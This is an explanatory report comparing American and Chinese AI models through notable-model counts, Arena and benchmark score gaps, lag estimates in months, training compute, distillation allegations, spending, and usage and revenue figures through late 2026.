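Epoch AI's researchers choose notable models by hand, using criteria such as an advance on the state of the art, historical importance or a high citation count. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not exhaustive. The list also counts a small model and a flagship equally, so a company that releases many models can raise its country's total. OpenAI (19) and Google (12) account for about three fifths of the American total, and Alibaba (11) for more than a third of the Chinese total. South Korea, in third place, had five notable models.

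Companies alone made 87 of the year's 95 notable models, and universities alone made one. Universities write most of China's papers, so paper counts are a weak guide to who builds models.

Epoch AI also counts large-scale models, which it defines by the amount of computing used to train them. It finds that over half of those it knows of are American and a quarter are Chinese, and that the Chinese share is growing.

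### Why last year's figures do not fit

In revised data from 12 February 2026, Stanford HAI finds that the United States and China both released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. The previous edition of the AI Index counted 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024, as Bett (2025) reported in *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024*. Comparing those older counts with the 2025 figures makes China's output seem to have doubled in a year, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database.

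The revised 2024 counts must therefore be above 50 and above 30. They are probably not much higher, because the world total fell by only three, though a sharp rise elsewhere could have offset a larger fall in the two countries. Stanford HAI gives country counts only for 2025. Its revised world totals are below.

| Year | Notable models worldwide, revised |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 55 |
| 2018 | 37 |
| 2019 | 68 |
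| 2020 | 50 |
| 2021 | 78 |
| 2022 | 91 |
| 2023 | 119 |
| 2024 | 98 |
| 2025 | 95 |

The revision at least doubled China's count for 2024 and raised the American count by at least a quarter. That suggests the compilers take longer to add Chinese models, although a change in how they apply the criteria could also explain the difference. The 2025 figures come from a copy of the database made six weeks after the year ended, so they will probably rise too, and China's may rise more.

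### What a 2.7% gap means

A count of models does not show how good they are. The best-known comparison uses Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 Arena points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. The Next Web (2026) reported gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points between US and Chinese models on major benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in 2023.

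DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the ByteDance model's score, and newspapers widely reported it as a 2.7% gap in performance.

Arena scores have no natural zero, so the percentage means little. Only the difference between two scores, D, carries information, because it predicts how people will vote:

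Chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a 39-point gap, the American model should win about 56% of votes against the Chinese one. With the 2023 gap of 300 or more points, it would have won at least 85%. Adding 1,000 points to every score would not change these predictions, but it would reduce the percentage gap from 2.7% to 1.6%.

Votes also measure what people prefer in ordinary use. Two models that both answer easy questions well will split the votes on those questions, even if one is much better at hard tasks.

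Other tests show a wider gap. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. CAISI (2026) estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, on a scale where 200 more points triple a model's odds of solving a task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the American model's odds were about three times as high. On Arena a month earlier, Claude Opus 4.6's odds of winning a vote against ByteDance's model were only 1.25 to 1.

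The result depended heavily on the choice of benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on three sets of competition mathematics problems. It scored 44% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model towards public tests, knowingly or not, and they choose which results to publish. As an American agency, CAISI has an interest in the outcome, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

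### The gap in months

Many analysts prefer to state the gap as the time since an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese one. New models arrive every few weeks or months and rarely have equal scores, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Analysts therefore have to compare the Chinese model with the next American model above it, which gives a short lag, or the one below it, which gives a long lag, or fit smooth lines through both countries' scores.

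*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier other models had reached the level of the best open-weight ones. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

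Fable 5 must have scored below 337, or it would have been the match for Kimi. If American scores had risen smoothly, they would have passed Kimi's between 93 and 177 days earlier, so a fair estimate of the lag is three to six months. The American companies may also have had stronger unreleased models.

The lag grows by a day each day until a new model comes out. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*) reported that Moonshot had unveiled the model in October, so counting from then would shorten the lag.

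| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | about 8 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed model | 3 months |

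The estimates do not show the American lead shrinking steadily. They use different tests, and two of them compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. On Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, the American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It then grew to about 9 by November 2025, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP.

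Epoch AI and Stanford HAI also disagree about who has led. Lynch writes that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since early 2025, which is true of the ranking based on Arena's votes. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

Percentages quoted in autumn 2026 use another scale. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Stanford HAI's 2.7% does not belong in the same series because it dates from March, when Bloomberg's figure was several times larger.

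### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Stanford HAI finds that American models are trained with more compute than Chinese ones but cautions that American companies no longer disclose their figures. The estimates below, in units of 10^24 operations, are from Epoch AI, which marks those for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max as speculative.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute | Epoch AI's index |
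|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 15 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

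Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 and scored slightly lower. GPT-5 used about an eighth as much as Grok 4 and scored higher. Compute alone doesn't determine a model's score, even within one country. The table counts only the compute used to train the finished model. It leaves out failed experiments and, for a model that learned from a rival's answers, the compute used to train that rival.

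### Why the gap is smaller than the difference in spending

One explanation for the narrowing gap is that followers can read published methods and build on models with open weights, which lets them avoid much of the cost of discovery. But the gap narrowed even though American companies have published less since 2023. Developers also did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Free access cannot explain why China in particular caught up, since Europeans can download the same models, yet Europe produced only two notable models that year.

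American officials put more weight on distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model.

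A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

In its accusations of distillation, Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to SCSP. Moonshot leads the open-weight field with about an eighth of Alibaba's volume, which may suggest that distillation does not explain most of the progress. The evidence is weak because the figures are one company's allegations, cover different periods and leave out the use of other American models. SCSP says that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

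The effects of reduced access to American models and chips may be better evidence. Z.ai has missed its November 2026 target for its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved, one person told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). A US rule in force since 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Ahmed (2026) estimates in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

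tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a related distinction between what Chinese developers could do with domestic chips, talent and data and what they derive from the United States. The present lag reflects both, so it is a poor forecast of the lag without American inputs.

Talent explains some of the rest. DeepSeek built its models with a few hundred people, most of whom had trained in China, so a competitive team does not need to be as large as the American ones. But China's talent is not especially concentrated. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. This spread should make it harder for China to build the single best model, though it gives the country more chances to produce a good one.

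Private investment figures also leave out much of China's AI development. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, which relied mainly on their own or a parent company's money in 2025, made about 18 of China's 30 notable models. In the United States, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which also fund their own work, made about 17 of 50. Among developers that depend on investors, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made 31 models, and Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax made 8. That ratio of about 4 to 1 is still far below the 23 to 1 ratio in private investment.

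The capital spending figures also omit some computing power. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports extensive smuggling of restricted Nvidia chips, which no company would list in its accounts. The amount is unknown, so smuggling could explain a little or much of the mismatch.

The last explanation is that most American AI spending does not go to final training runs. If a rented Nvidia H100 costs $3 an hour and does 1.5 × 10^18 useful operations in that time, training Grok 4 would have cost about $1 billion and Kimi K2 Thinking about $8 million. Both are small compared with the $410 billion that the four largest American spenders invested in 2025, or even the $16.3 billion that OpenAI spent on computing.

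The rest of the spending pays for experiments, serving users and cloud customers. This is the best of these explanations for why spending differs so much when model quality differs so little, because a company with more users needs more data centres even if its model is only slightly better. It does not show how the money is divided between serving and research.

### Users and revenue

American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Price is a large part of the appeal. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

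China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the 30 days to 7 October 2026. It handled about 85 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenRouter passes requests from customers in many countries to many companies' models. Its ranking probably overstates Chinese models' share of all use, because large buyers of American models often deal directly with OpenAI or Anthropic.

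The comparison is very different by revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $5.7 billion a month, according to Fortune's November report on its securities filing. Those 85 trillion tokens would have cost about $300 million if all of them were priced at $3.48 per million, DeepSeek's price for output from the larger V4 Pro. The true figure is surely much lower, because most tokens are input, which costs less. DeepSeek would not receive all of it either, since other companies can host an open-weight model and keep the fee.

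Williams (2026) suggests in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Revenue figures do not yet show this, because American sales have grown along with the use of Chinese models. Unpaid use can still give Chinese models a lasting position, and the House chairs warned that removing them from American companies' systems later would take years.
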